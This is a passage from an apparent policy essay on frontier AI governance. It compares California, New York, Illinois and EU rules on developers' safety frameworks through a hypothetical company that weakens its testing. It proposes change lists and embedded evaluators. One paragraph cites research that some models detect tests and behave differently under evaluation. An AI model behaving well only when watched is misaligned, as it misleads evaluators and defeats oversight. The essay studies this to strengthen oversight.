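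The developer still decides a great deal. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, such as thresholds and outside assessment, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or the length of any test. The law also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change counts. Nor does the developer have to wait before acting on a change. If the law covered Calder, the company could decide on day twelve to cut the outside test to ten days, launch that afternoon, and publish its reasons on day forty-two, after customers had been using the model for a month.

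The law restricts Calder's other workaround, the preview, more tightly. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, with an exception for people who are mainly developing or evaluating it. A preview for 200,000 subscribers would therefore count as deployment, and Calder would have to publish a transparency report by the time it began. But Calder's thirty-day rule uses the word "release", and the statute doesn't define the terms in a company's own framework.

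The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but Meta declined in 2025. Signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Zhu adds that they must assess the framework at least every twelve months, write a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. This deadline is much shorter than California's. But a changelog as vague as Calder's could still meet the requirement.

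New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely follows the Californian one. Developers must review their plans every year and justify changes within 30 days, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The law also creates a state office, funded by fees on developers, that can issue rules. That office might eventually give developers less room to interpret the law themselves. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that enforcement begins in January 2027, and that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one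 up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

Illinois went further in July 2026, enacting a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement and that the Illinois penalties match New York's.

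The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that legislators advanced to the final stages of debate, would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from tying the fee to the audit's result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report any material deviation from the law's requirements, along with the developer's rationale. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Since the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the report could work as a public register of breaches.

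The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the gradual bias that Moore and his colleagues described in accounting could appear here too. Zhu raises a different problem, which is that an auditor who reads only the current framework accepts every earlier change as the new baseline. If Calder had cut its test from thirty days to ten in March, such an auditor could confirm in December that Calder completed all ten days without noticing that the test had been shortened.

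The fines are small for companies of this size: $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. If waiting eighteen days would cost Calder $2 million, the fine would be cheaper, though a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine. The state laws also may not last. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) noted in April that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, and that his policy framework called for federal law to override those laws.

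### Listing every change

Zhu proposes a simple addition to these rules. A developer that revises its framework would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers could check against the text. A justification explains why a framework changed, but readers also need to know exactly what changed. Calder's list might read:

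- Outside testing before release: weakened, from thirty days to ten.
- Repair of serious flaws: weakened, from a requirement to an aim.
- Monitoring of biology-related use: added.

This list would take a few minutes to read, and anyone could compare it with the two versions. Zhu argues that a redline would also meet the duty, but a list like Calder's would be more useful to most readers because they wouldn't have to work out which edits matter.

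The old versions have to stay public too. Anthropic publishes an itemised changelog describing four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers can't verify the changelog.

The proposal would make changes visible but wouldn't prevent them. Calder could list the cut from thirty days to ten and still make it. A list might discourage bad changes, because a safety committee may hesitate to publish a line marked "weakened", which journalists would find more easily. No regulator has tried this, so the effect is a guess. Developers would also judge the direction of their own changes, and could list a mixed change as "clarified". The AI Office already receives successive versions from signatories, so it could check a sample of the lists. It could also ask for a comparison with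 the first version, so that small cuts don't add up unnoticed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone inside Calder could check whether it really tested its model for thirty days, which published text can't show. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a developer with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but thezvi thinks they haven't fully delivered it.

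METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what this kind of access can achieve. METR could estimate how much faster the company was improving its models, which outsiders couldn't have worked out from published documents. According to thezvi's summary of another review, METR questioned the methods of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. These reviews show that outsiders can use internal evidence and disagree with the company about it, but they don't show what would happen if an evaluator found a serious breach the week before a launch.

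The promises also give evaluators access but no power to stop anything. In the Navy, the safety office can halt a certification. At Calder, an embedded evaluator could tell the committee that eighteen days of testing were missing, and the committee could still approve the launch. Her report would still matter if she could publish it without Calder's permission, or if a regulator received it. An evaluator who spends years among the same colleagues may also adopt their views, so it would make sense to rotate evaluators and have someone outside the company pay them.

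Testing models may become less reliable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that some recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. Rost offers the wider argument as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six governance systems. If it is correct, embedded evaluators may be most dependable when they check what people did, such as when Calder's committee signed a waiver, because a model that behaves well only during tests can't alter that date, at least as long as people keep the records.

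### The costs of strict rules

People may avoid a strict approval process, just as workers at the Dutch coke factory skipped precautions they thought impractical. If Calder's waiver process takes twenty-one days and the remaining tests take eighteen, a product team has no good reason to request a waiver. Most teams would finish the tests, as the rule intends, but a team under heavy pressure might call the launch a preview and go ahead without asking anyone. A committee that decides within two days gives people less reason to avoid it, even if it often says no.

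Companies also need a way to hear about breaches that nobody asked permission for. California's law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the law, including a breach of the company's own framework. Large developers must offer them an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The main protections don't cover staff outside these roles, such as a marketing employee who notices that the launch date fell before the end of testing.

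Holding companies to their promises may also lead them to promise less. California's law excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a developer that breaks its own framework. A lawyer advising Calder would therefore want to replace "thirty days" with "appropriate outside testing", which is much harder to breach.

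Anthropic's compliance framework for California fits this prediction, if Calvin is right that it is weaker than the main policy. The reason Amodei gives, flexibility, could be true even if the risk of fines also played a part. Because this is only one company, we can't tell from it how common the pattern is.

Legislators could reduce the problem by setting minimum standards, such as thirty days of outside testing, that would apply to Calder however vaguely its framework was worded. But legislators, like Calder's drafters, would have to guess about models that nobody has built, and a law is usually much harder to correct than a company policy. Regulators could instead reduce penalties for companies that promptly disclose and repair a breach. California's Attorney General may already have some room to do this, because the penalty depends on severity. The discount would have to be large enough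 to encourage disclosure, but small enough that Calder couldn't plan a breach, confess on the day of the launch and treat the reduced fine as a fee.
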